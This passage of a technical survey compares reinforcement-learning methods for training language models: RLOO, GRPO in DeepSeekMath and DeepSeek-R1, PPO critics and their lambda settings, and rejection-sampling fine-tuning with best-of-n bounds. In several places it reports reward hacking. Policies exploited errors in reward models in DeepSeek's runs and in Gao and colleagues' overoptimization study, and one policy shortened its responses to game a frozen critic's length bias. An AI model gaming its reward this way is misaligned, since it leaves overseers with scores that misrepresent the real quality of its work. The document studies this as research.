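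Most of the remaining gain comes from sampling several responses per prompt. Some of that gain may reflect more data, since sampling four responses per prompt generates twice as many responses as sampling two in the same number of steps. More samples did not always help. On dialogue with Pythia, RLOO did better with two samples than with four.

Two results suggest that PPO was not at its best. On dialogue with Llama, its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples and 104.4 for DPO. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model replied in one short sentence that this can cause muscle soreness or injury. The answer is correct, but a judge asked which response is more helpful will usually choose a fuller one. PPO also scored only 67.6% on the Reddit summaries. Huang and colleagues reached nearly 80% with careful PPO on a model of the same size,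 though with a different judge, which is about level with RLOO's 77.9%.

The learning-rate search was also slightly narrower for PPO, with two values tried instead of RLOO's three. This probably made little difference, because the extra value was higher than the $10^{-6}$ that the team ended up using for every method. But $10^{-6}$ was the lowest value in both searches, so a lower one might have worked better for PPO or RLOO.

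The study has other limits. The team used GPT-4 in place of human raters throughout and did not check its judgments against people's. They also did not examine what happens when a policy optimizes the reward model so hard that the responses get worse, and all their models had about 7 billion parameters. Still, the results show that a method from 1992, with one response per prompt and no critic, trained a pretrained model stably and at least as well as a standard PPO setup prepared with ordinary care.

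### DeepSeekMath

GRPO first appeared in a project on mathematics. Shao and colleagues started from DeepSeekMath-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT on worked solutions. They trained it further on about 144,000 questions related to two benchmarks, GSM8K (school problems) and MATH (competition problems). The model generated 64 responses of at most 1,024 tokens to each question, and a reward model trained on labels based on whether answers were correct scored them. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$ and the KL coefficient 0.04.

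In its first application, GRPO updated the policy only once per batch. The policy was therefore still the one that had generated the responses, so every ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ equaled 1 and the clip had no effect. GRPO was then REINFORCE with a group baseline. It differed from RLOO in dividing by the standard deviation and by response length, and in where it placed the KL penalty.

| Benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
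|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (school problems in Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (Chinese school problems) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

The model improved on the two Chinese benchmarks even though its reinforcement learning questions covered only GSM8K and MATH. It scored 51.7% on MATH, close to GPT-4's 52.9% at the time.

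To test what the model had gained from reinforcement learning, Shao and colleagues also drew many answers per question. They measured how often the most common answer was correct and how often at least one answer was correct. Reinforcement learning improved the first measure but not the second. The model therefore seems to have become more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, with no sign that it could solve problems it had previously failed in every attempt. The team suspected that this result was partly due to their simple way of sampling answers and their choice of questions, which all came from the SFT data.

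GRPO can also use a reward model that scores each step of a solution. The algorithm normalizes these scores across all steps of all responses in the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for the steps that end at or after it. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this worked better than a single score at the end. Tokens in the same response can therefore have different advantages without a critic, but this requires a reward model that can score individual steps.

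In the DeepSeekMath experiments, GRPO did better than versions of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on correct responses. The experiments did not include PPO, which uses a critic, so the argument for dropping the critic was based on the memory and compute it requires and the difficulty of training it, rather than on a direct comparison of results.

### DeepSeek-R1

A year later, DeepSeek used GRPO at a far larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. At 16 bytes per parameter, a critic of the same size would have added about 10.7 terabytes of memory.

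The first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained without SFT. Its reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. Programs computed both. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for reasoning tasks because, in large runs, the policy had learned to exploit their errors, and because retraining them would have required more computation and complicated the pipeline.

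Each training step used 32 questions with sixteen responses each, or 512 responses, for about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 steps. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and twice that after step 8,200. The learning rate was $3\times10^{-6}$ and the KL coefficient was only 0.001. Every 400 steps, the latest policy replaced the reference model, so the KL penalty kept the policy near a recent version of itself instead of its starting point.

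On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked and revised its own work, although it had been given no examples of this. But its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.

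For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers began with SFT on thousands of readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and further SFT. Nature Asia reports that this model scored 79.8%, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero, so R1-Zero had most of the mathematical ability without the extra stages. The last round of reinforcement learning also covered general requests, using trained reward models for helpfulness and safety. The developers used these preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training on them led the policy to exploit errors in the reward models, which GRPO's removal of the critic did not prevent.

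DeepSeek also loosened PPO's usual clip when training R1. The policy generated 8,192 responses at a time and made sixteen updates from them, so by the last update it differed slightly from the policy that had generated them. Yet in the first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set $\epsilon$ to 10, where PPO typically uses 0.2. With that setting, the clip never affects responses with a negative advantage, and it affects those with a positive advantage only when the ratio exceeds 11. DeepSeek reports that a lower value cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable. This fits what Ahmadian and colleagues found about clipping on a model almost a hundred times smaller than R1.

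R1-Zero's scores do not show that GRPO is better than PPO, because DeepSeek did not train a model of that size with a critic for comparison. The scores also depended on a strong base model, reliable rewards and a lot of computation.

### The λ setting in PPO

DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on a smaller model in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature*. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active, on MATH problems with each algorithm. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the default in most open implementations, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. At $\lambda = 1$, PPO improved substantially and came close to GRPO.

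The formula for generalized advantage estimation suggests why. In a token's advantage, the gap between the actual reward and the critic's last prediction is weighted by $\lambda$ raised to the number of tokens still to come. At $\lambda = 0.95$, that weight is 7% for the first token of a 53-token summary, 0.6% for a token 100 places before the end of a mathematical solution, and practically zero for tokens further back. The advantages of early tokens in a long response therefore depend almost entirely on changes in the critic's predictions over the next few dozen tokens, and hardly at all on whether the answer was correct. Huang and colleagues got good results with 0.95 on the short Reddit summaries, but the same setting makes training on long solutions depend far more on the critic.

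At $\lambda = 1$, the critic serves only as a baseline and PPO differs little from GRPO, so the similar results are unsurprising. Ahmadian and colleagues had seen the same pattern on dialogue a year and a half earlier, when most of PPO's deficit on Llama disappeared with the critic still in place. Together, the two comparisons indicate that much of PPO's weakness came from the inherited value of $\lambda$.

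DeepSeek's developers add that a critic is especially hard to train for long reasoning. The model may later correct a mistake, so it is hard to predict from an unfinished response whether the final answer will be correct. This is a strong argument against relying on the critic's intermediate predictions. It is a weaker argument against a critic at $\lambda = 1$, where a poor baseline adds noise without changing the average direction of the update. The stronger objection in that case is that the critic needs nearly as much memory as the policy and, in this test, produced no better result.

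They also suggest that PPO's KL penalty discourages long responses. PPO subtracts a penalty at every token, so the total grows with the length of the response. But RLOO, which has no critic, subtracts the same total from its reward. The objection is therefore to putting the KL penalty in the reward, and PPO could also move it into the loss.

The comparison covers one small model and one task, and the supplement presents the results in a single graph. The comparison doesn't show how a better-trained critic would have performed.

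### Use in 2026

After R1, GRPO spread quickly. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) calls it the most popular reinforcement learning algorithm for reasoning tasks and attributes this to R1's success. DeepSeek still uses it, including for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) gives the model's release date as April 23, 2026. According to the model card, DeepSeek first trained separate expert models for different subjects with SFT and GRPO. It then combined their skills in one model by on-policy distillation, in which a model generates its own responses and learns to match its teachers' token probabilities on them. DeepSeek trained the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, the same way.

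Yang, Jiang and colleagues survey the field in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). They find that methods without a critic dominate current practice, and that nearly all methods assign credit from the final outcome of complete responses. They consider training with a critic underexplored, and note that some researchers expect it to help with long tasks.

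## When a learned critic still pays

GRPO and RLOO give every token of a response the same advantage, regardless of which part made the difference. Working out how much each part contributed to the outcome is called credit assignment. A critic can help with this because it predicts the chance of success at every token. In 2025, several teams found ways to train critics on long reasoning, and in 2026 others reported better results with a critic than with GRPO. In the broadest comparison so far, a critic helped most when each update used few responses, and GRPO usually caught up when each update used more.

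### What a group baseline leaves out

Suppose a model solves a problem in half its attempts. In one attempt, the first three steps are correct, the fourth contains an error, the fifth builds on that error, and the final answer is wrong. The table gives each step's advantage under a group baseline (without GRPO's division by the standard deviation) and under a perfect critic. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, and the chances of success are invented.

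| Step | Chance of success, before → after | Group baseline | Critic, $\lambda=0$ | Critic, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | 0.5 → 0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| 2, correct | 0.6 → 0.7 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| 3, correct | 0.7 → 0.8 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| 4, error | 0.8 → 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| 5, builds on the error | 0.2 → 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

With $\lambda=0$, the critic's predictions locate the error. With $\lambda=1$, even a perfect critic gives the three correct steps negative advantages in this attempt. Training still reinforces those steps in the long run, because attempts that contain them succeed more often than attempts without them. The same is true of the group baseline. Both methods assign credit correctly on average, so the practical question is how many responses it takes for the errors to average out.

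Group methods also need several complete responses to each prompt, and Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *S3AC* that the whole group is held up until its slowest response is finished. A critic needs only one response per prompt. REINFORCE++ also needs only one, but it takes its baseline from the whole batch, so easy and hard problems share the same baseline. VinePPO has no critic and estimates the chance of success partway through a response by generating several new endings from that point. According to Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, this extra generation takes a great deal of compute.

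### Early critics and the repairs of 2025

The critic in the original pipeline started as a copy of the reward model, whose output means little before the end-of-text marker. At the start of training, such a critic's predictions are unreliable for almost every token of a long solution.

With verifiable rewards, there is no reward model from which to initialize the critic, and a critic with a new, untrained output layer also predicts poorly at first. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues report an explained variance of −32 at the start of one run. Explained variance is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than a constant, so the critic's errors had 33 times the variance of the outcomes.

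The other problem was the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95, which leaves the final reward almost no weight at the early tokens of a long solution. Even 0.999 is too low for a 10,000-token solution, because the weight at the first token is only 0.00005.

VC-PPO (2025) addressed both problems. Before reinforcement learning began, it trained the critic alone on responses from the fixed starting policy. It also used separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. With $\lambda=1$, the critic learns from the actual outcome at every token, while the policy's advantages can still use a lower value.

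VAPO, from the same year, adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $T$ of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T}.$$

The weight of the final reward at the first token is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length. The weight is 51% for $\alpha=1.5$, 14% for $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.005% for $\alpha=0.1$, so training with a smaller $\alpha$ relies more heavily on the critic's intermediate predictions. Open-Reasoner-Zero, also from 2025, used plain PPO with $\lambda=1$, so its critic served only as a baseline.

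Shan and colleagues tested how much the VC-PPO repairs help by training Qwen3-8B-Base with their own version of VC-PPO and, for comparison, with GRPO and RLOO. VC-PPO learned faster at first, but its lead faded. It finished with an average of 50.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.2% for GRPO and 49.9% for RLOO. Across runs with different random seeds, it was about level with GRPO. In this test, the repairs made PPO competitive on long reasoning but not clearly better.

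### Batch size, length and reliance on the critic

Most papers that report better results with a critic compare the methods at only one batch size. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO started from the same model and used the same policy loss, so they differed only in their advantage estimates.

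Most runs trained small networks to control a pendulum or a simulated running cheetah over 5, 25 or 200 actions, with one reward at the end. In mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model wrote solutions of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal tasks, Qwen3.5-4B ran commands in a sandbox for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, and hidden tests determined the reward. Batch size here means the number of responses in each policy update. PPO sampled one response per prompt and GRPO up to sixteen. PPO used VAPO's formula for $\lambda$ with different values of $\alpha$.

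Wei and colleagues explain the effect of batch size by how closely each method's gradient points in the right direction. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient and the true one, so that $c=1$ means the same direction. Let $\nu$ be the noise scale, the variance of the gradient from one response divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine is approximately

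$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but cannot raise the cosine above $c$. Suppose PPO's critic is slightly wrong but reduces noise, so that PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=500$, while GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=2{,}000$. With 100 responses, the expected cosine is 0.33 for PPO and 0.22 for GRPO. With 10,000 responses, it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.91 for GRPO. The two are equal at about 2,170 responses.

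Longer tasks make the gradient noisier because a single reward is the feedback for more actions. The team proved an upper bound on the variance that grows in proportion to the number of actions. For the simulated cheetah, they measured a GRPO noise scale of 144 with 5 actions and 4,032 with 200.

The results with language models follow the expected pattern. The table shows average test scores in percent.

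| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
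| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, PPO led by up to 2.7 points with small batches. At 1,024 responses, GRPO matched the versions of PPO that relied lightly on the critic and beat the version that relied on it heavily. In the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 512 responses, but all methods were level at 2,048.

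The control tasks isolate the effect of length better because only the number of actions changes. On the pendulum with 5 actions, GRPO beat the PPO version that relied most on its critic at every batch size. With 25 actions, it did so at batches of 256 responses or more, and with 200 actions, only at 65,536. On the cheetah with 200 actions, the two PPO versions that relied less on the critic stayed ahead of GRPO even at the largest batch size.

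In the same control tasks, PPO with $\lambda=1$ scored within 0.004 of PPO with $\alpha=1.5$ at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. The critic evidently helped as a baseline, and using its intermediate predictions as well added almost nothing.

A learned critic is worth using when it saves more compute on generating responses than its own training uses. In the terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ and 128 responses per update took an estimated 91 GPU-hours and scored slightly higher than GRPO did with 512 responses and 342 GPU-hours. The estimate leaves out about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all PPO runs on these tasks shared. Even if all of that pretraining were counted toward one run, PPO would use less than half as much compute as GRPO. At 2,048 responses per update, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less compute.

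The terminal experiments used only one training run for each combination of method and batch size, so they don't show how much scores vary between runs. The critics also received information hidden from the policy: the reference answer and solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks. In mathematics, training with a critic that lacked this information gave validation accuracy within 0.9 points of the original. Wei and colleagues report no such check for the terminal tasks, where PPO's lead was largest.

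### S3AC, from 1.5 to 397 billion parameters

Shen and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory trained critics for much larger models. They found that pretraining a critic on the starting policy's responses, as in VC-PPO, gives it too few examples of long solutions that succeed. When their 35-billion-parameter model wrote more than 24,000 tokens, 5.0% of its answers were correct at the start and 61.8% were correct after 1,600 steps of reinforcement learning. A critic that has seen only the early responses can easily learn that long responses fail, just as the policy begins to succeed with them. Their method, S3AC, therefore pretrains the critic on responses from policies of different strengths.

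The more varied dataset raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 79.9 to 80.8, but it also contained five times as many responses, so variety may not fully explain the gain.

Another difficulty is that the new output layer can dominate the gradient early in training. In the 35-billion-parameter critic, it had only 2,048 parameters but accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm in the first ten updates. A standard limit on the size of the gradient then shrinks the updates to the rest of the network too. Smaller starting weights reduced the critic's early loss from 0.72 to 0.45, but its final loss fell only from 0.24 to 0.21. Raising the gradient limit from 1 to 10 reduced the share of updates it affected from 99.7% to 12.5% but did not change the final loss.

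S3AC also uses the critic to choose prompts. Before the policy responds to a prompt, the critic estimates the prompt's difficulty, and the method combines this estimate with the results of past attempts. It favors prompts with an estimated success rate near 50%, so that there are fewer groups in which every response gets the same reward.

With several responses per prompt, the main comparison was against GRPO-X, a version of GRPO with several recent improvements. With one response per prompt, the alternatives were REINFORCE++ and FlashREINFORCE, which both take their baselines from the batch. The table gives average benchmark scores, and its last three rows show the better of REINFORCE++ and FlashREINFORCE.

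| Model | Responses per prompt | Without a critic | S3AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 16 | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 8 | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| Intern-S2-397B | 8 | 85.1 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 | 40.4 | 43.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 1 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 1 | 70.4 | 80.9 |

The largest gain came at 35 billion parameters with one response per prompt. Both methods without a critic improved at first and then got worse, while S3AC kept most of its gains through 1,600 steps. On R1-Distill-1.5B, however, FlashREINFORCE did slightly better than S3AC.

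The gains over GRPO-X are harder to attribute to the critic. At 35 billion parameters, choosing prompts by difficulty accounts for about 1.5 points of the 4.1-point gain. S3AC did not choose prompts this way at 397 billion parameters, so prompt selection cannot explain its lead there. But on both larger models, GRPO-X included a method for controlling the policy's randomness, and S3AC did not. Shen and colleagues also did not systematically repeat training with different random seeds. Each step of S3AC took 27 to 40% longer than a step of GRPO-X.

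### Critics that miss the turning points

A critic can predict well which responses will succeed and still fail to detect where a response goes wrong. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 64 responses and had the policy generate 128 to 256 endings from each of 19 intermediate points per response. The share of correct endings estimates the true chance of success from that point. This share often rose or fell sharply within a response, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. The team calls this value flattening.

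Part of their explanation is the critic's loss. With $\lambda=1$, the target at every token is the final reward $R$. If $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average over the response, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{mean}_t\big[(R-v_t)^2\big] = (R-\bar v)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_t[v_t].$$

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so any change in the prediction across the response adds to the loss. For a correct response, predictions of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a loss of 0.177, but a constant prediction with the same average gives 0.134. With unlimited data and a flexible enough critic, the true chances of success would still minimize the average loss over all responses. The penalty therefore matters because real critics have limited data and flexibility. Neighboring tokens also have almost the same preceding text, so they produce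 nearly identical updates, which pull their predictions together.

*Unlocking the Critic* contains separate evidence of the same weakness. After 256 tokens of a response, its critic scored successful attempts above failed ones in 96% of pairs, mostly because it could recognize hard problems. When both attempts were at the same problem, its ranking was close to chance after 256 tokens and correct in only 84% of pairs after 4,096.

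Li, Yan and colleagues propose training the critic at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, with an extra point near the end of long ones. This reduced its error by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. They did not change how the policy trains. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was as follows:

| Starting model | PPO | GRPO | PPO with sparse critic training |
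|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |

The gain in score shrinks from 8 on the smaller model to 2 on the larger one. It also depends on where the points are placed. With three random points instead of fixed ones, the smaller model scored 36.6, slightly below ordinary PPO, so using fewer points does not produce the gain by itself.

### Critics that reason before they score

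Shan and colleagues think the usual critic is too limited because it has to produce its prediction in a single pass through the network, although judging a half-finished proof may take several steps of reasoning. They trained ordinary critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, with ten random seeds for each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied widely between seeds. Shen and colleagues did get a lower loss with a 397-billion-parameter critic than with a 35-billion-parameter one, but trained the two on different amounts of data.

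Shan's team replaced the ordinary critic with a language model that writes out its reasoning, then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average success rate. The critic first imitates reasoning written by GPT-5, then trains with reinforcement learning on actual outcomes. For an outcome $r$ and a prediction $\hat v$, its reward is $1-(r-\hat v)^2$.

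GPT-5 was a poor critic, with a mean squared error of 0.129, because its predictions were not calibrated to this particular policy's ability. The much smaller critic reached 0.051 after training. In one example, it estimated the chance of success at 0.6 after a correct start and at 0.1 after the policy wrongly dismissed a valid solution.

Training Qwen3-8B-Base with this critic gave an average of 51.9% on the six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for the team's version of VC-PPO and 50.2% for GRPO. The advantage held up in repeated runs. But each round of training took about 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary PPO, which is a lot for a gain of 1.5 points. The experiments do not compare the methods using the same amount of computation.

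### A frozen critic as the reward

A critic that can predict whether a response will succeed can also replace the program that checks the answer. Li, Li and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter model and its critic with ordinary PPO, which used about 560,000 responses with checked answers. They then froze the critic and continued training the policy with the critic's score at the last token as the only reward.

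The raw score did not work as a reward because the critic scored longer responses lower, even when they were equally correct. Within 100 steps, the policy had shortened its responses by 73%. The team corrected the score for length and used a fixed threshold to convert it to a reward of 0 or 1. This reward agreed with the answer checker on 93.4% of the 512 responses used to fit the correction and threshold.

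After 300 further steps, the model's average on four benchmarks rose from 40.0% to 41.1%, while PPO with checked answers rose from 40.0% to 41.8%. Because both rewards produced so little improvement, the similar scores are weak evidence that the critic can replace the checker.

More usefully, the critic can score unfinished responses, which an answer checker cannot score properly. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half of the responses in each batch were cut off. Training on the critic's scores gave an average validation score of 47.6% in 264 GPU-hours, compared with 46.6% in 327 GPU-hours for PPO with the answer checker under the same limit. PPO with a limit of 5,120 tokens reached 48.3%, but took 388 GPU-hours.

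A critic becomes unreliable if it judges too early. Cutting responses off at 1,024 tokens left only 0.7% of them complete, and most of the responses the critic marked as successful were not. Validation accuracy fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

These experiments also suggest that critics did not cause all of PPO's instability on long reasoning. The early runs made 2 to 16 updates from each batch and failed whether or not the critic supplied the reward. Both kinds of run became stable with a single update from the full batch.

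### When to use a critic

A critic is most useful when each response is long or takes a lot of compute to generate, so that only a few hundred go into each update. The S3AC results are consistent with this, since its 35-billion-parameter runs with GRPO-X split each batch of 4,096 responses into eight updates of 512, with some responses up to 50,000 tokens long. PPO also led clearly at 512 in the terminal tasks of Wei and colleagues. The 397-billion-parameter runs used 1,024 responses per update, and nobody has tested whether GRPO would catch up at that model size with larger batches.

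When responses are short and take little compute to generate, GRPO with large batches gives about the same results as training with a learned critic, while using less compute and no memory for a critic. The quality of the critic matters too. With 256 responses per update, ordinary PPO fell behind GRPO on Li, Yan and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, but Wei's pretrained critics were still slightly ahead of GRPO in mathematics at that batch size.

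When each prompt gets only one response, a critic provides the only baseline in these comparisons that adapts to each problem's difficulty. This adaptation made a large difference at 35 billion parameters but not consistently at 1.5 billion. All these language-model studies used tasks with verifiable rewards, so they do not overturn the earlier finding that a critic adds little in preference training with short responses.

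The results are most consistent on $\lambda$. The successful versions of PPO set it to 1 or use VAPO's formula with a fairly large $\alpha$, so the final outcome keeps a substantial weight at every token. This limits how precisely a critic can identify a late error, even though better credit assignment is the usual argument for using a critic. The best evidence for that argument is S3AC's lead over GRPO-X, because GRPO-X already gets a separate baseline for each prompt from the group. But the two methods differ in other ways, and no experiment with a language model has yet separated the benefit of a better baseline from that of better credit assignment within a response.

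## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a policy on its own responses without a critic, an advantage or a policy-gradient algorithm. It generates several responses to each prompt, keeps the good ones and trains on them with the ordinary SFT loss. Meta used it for the chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. In mathematics experiments from 2025, one version came within 0.2 points of GRPO. In a smaller study from 2026, a version that sampled only once fell 8 to 11 points short.

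### The algorithm

1. The current policy generates $n$ responses to each prompt, at a temperature high enough to make them differ.
2. A reward model or a checking program scores them.
3. The highest-scoring response to each prompt goes into a new dataset. With a checking program, every correct response can go in.
4. A model trains on this dataset with the SFT loss.
5. The new model can then become the policy for another round.

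These steps can run separately. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) point out in *RAFT* that only one model has to be in memory at a time, so peak memory use is no higher than for SFT. When a reward model picks the best response, only the ranking of the scores matters, not their scale. An optional KL penalty can be subtracted from each response's score before ranking.

The main cost is generation. If the policy writes 64 responses and keeps one, the other 63 contribute nothing to the gradient.

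### What the failures would have added

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For $n$ fresh responses to a prompt, REINFORCE without a baseline moves the parameters along

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,R_i=1}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

The right-hand side is an SFT update on the correct responses, apart from the step size. One step of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on fresh responses is therefore REINFORCE without a baseline. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this argument to present their version of the method as an approximation to a policy gradient.

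Leaving out the failures amounts to using no baseline, so it does not change the average direction of that step, but it makes the step noisier. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the responses have weights of 1 and 0 without a baseline, and the average squared weight is $p$. With a baseline of $p$, the weights are $1-p$ and $-p$, and the average squared weight is $p(1-p)$. The baseline therefore reduces the average squared weight only from 0.10 to 0.09 for a hard problem with $p=0.1$, but from 0.90 to 0.09 for an easy problem with $p=0.9$.

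At $p=1$, the policy always answers correctly, so the true gradient is zero. Fine-tuning still raises the probability of the correct solutions the policy sampled and lowers the probability of equally correct ones it did not. Over many steps, this can narrow the range of its responses.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning matches REINFORCE only for the first update from each set of responses, and it usually makes several. It lowers the probability of wrong answers only indirectly, by raising the probability of correct ones. When every response to a prompt is wrong, that prompt provides no training signal, which is also true in RLOO and GRPO.

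### How far selection moves the policy

Best-of-$n$ selection changes the distribution of responses in a predictable way. Rank all possible responses by score, and let $u$ be the share of the policy's probability that lies at or below a given response. If no single response is very likely, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a random sample. All $n$ samples fall below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the best of them has density $nu^{n-1}$. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of a response at rank $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence from the original policy is

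$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du \;=\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. They also proved that the selected response beats a single response from the original policy at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, as judged by the same score.

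| Responses per prompt | Bound on KL (nats) | Bound on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The true KL divergence can be much smaller than the formula gives when some responses are likely. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has two equally probable responses. The worse one is selected only if all $n$ samples produce it, so as $n$ grows, the better one is almost always selected. The divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 nats for $n=64$ and keeps growing with $n$. The formula is usually close for long responses, because its error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability of the most likely response. If that probability is one in a million, the error for $n=64$ is at most 0.008 nats.

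Even selecting the best of 1,000 samples moves the policy by less than 6 nats, whereas the two PPO runs that went wrong for Huang and colleagues reached about 50 and 85. A single round of selection therefore has a built-in limit that PPO lacks, though repeated rounds loosen it. If fine-tuning reproduced the best-of-$n$ distribution perfectly, a second round of best-of-$n$ would be equivalent to best-of-$n^2$ from the original policy, so two rounds with eight responses each would have the same effect as one round with 64. In practice, fine-tuning only roughly matches the selected distribution, and the bound does not cover the difference.

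### Selecting on an imperfect score

The bound limits how far the policy moves, but the policy can still get worse. The more responses are sampled, the more likely it is that the reward model overrates the one it scores highest.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model played the part of the labelers. It judged 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices. The team then used a small reward model to select responses and the large one to measure how good they really were. As $n$ grew, the true score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the results fit

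$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model (this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

The formula implies that the true score declines slowly after its peak. The peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the score returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at $n=64$, the gain would not disappear until about $n=890{,}000$. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the true score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the small reward models were hardly better than chance.

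Noise in the score explains some of the shortfall. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high score then raises quality by only half as much as the score. But this kind of noise never makes quality fall, so the decline at large $n$ must have another cause.

PPO over-optimized the same reward models. It needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, but the two methods had similar true scores when their scores from the small reward model were equal. PPO's highest true score was slightly better. The true scores came from a reward model rather than from people, and the best-of-$n$ runs did not fine-tune a model on the selected responses.

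### From expert iteration to ReST

The loop comes from research on games. In expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in 2017, a fast network learns to imitate a slower, stronger player. The improved network then helps build an even stronger player. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the slower player is the policy itself, given many attempts and a filter that selects among them.

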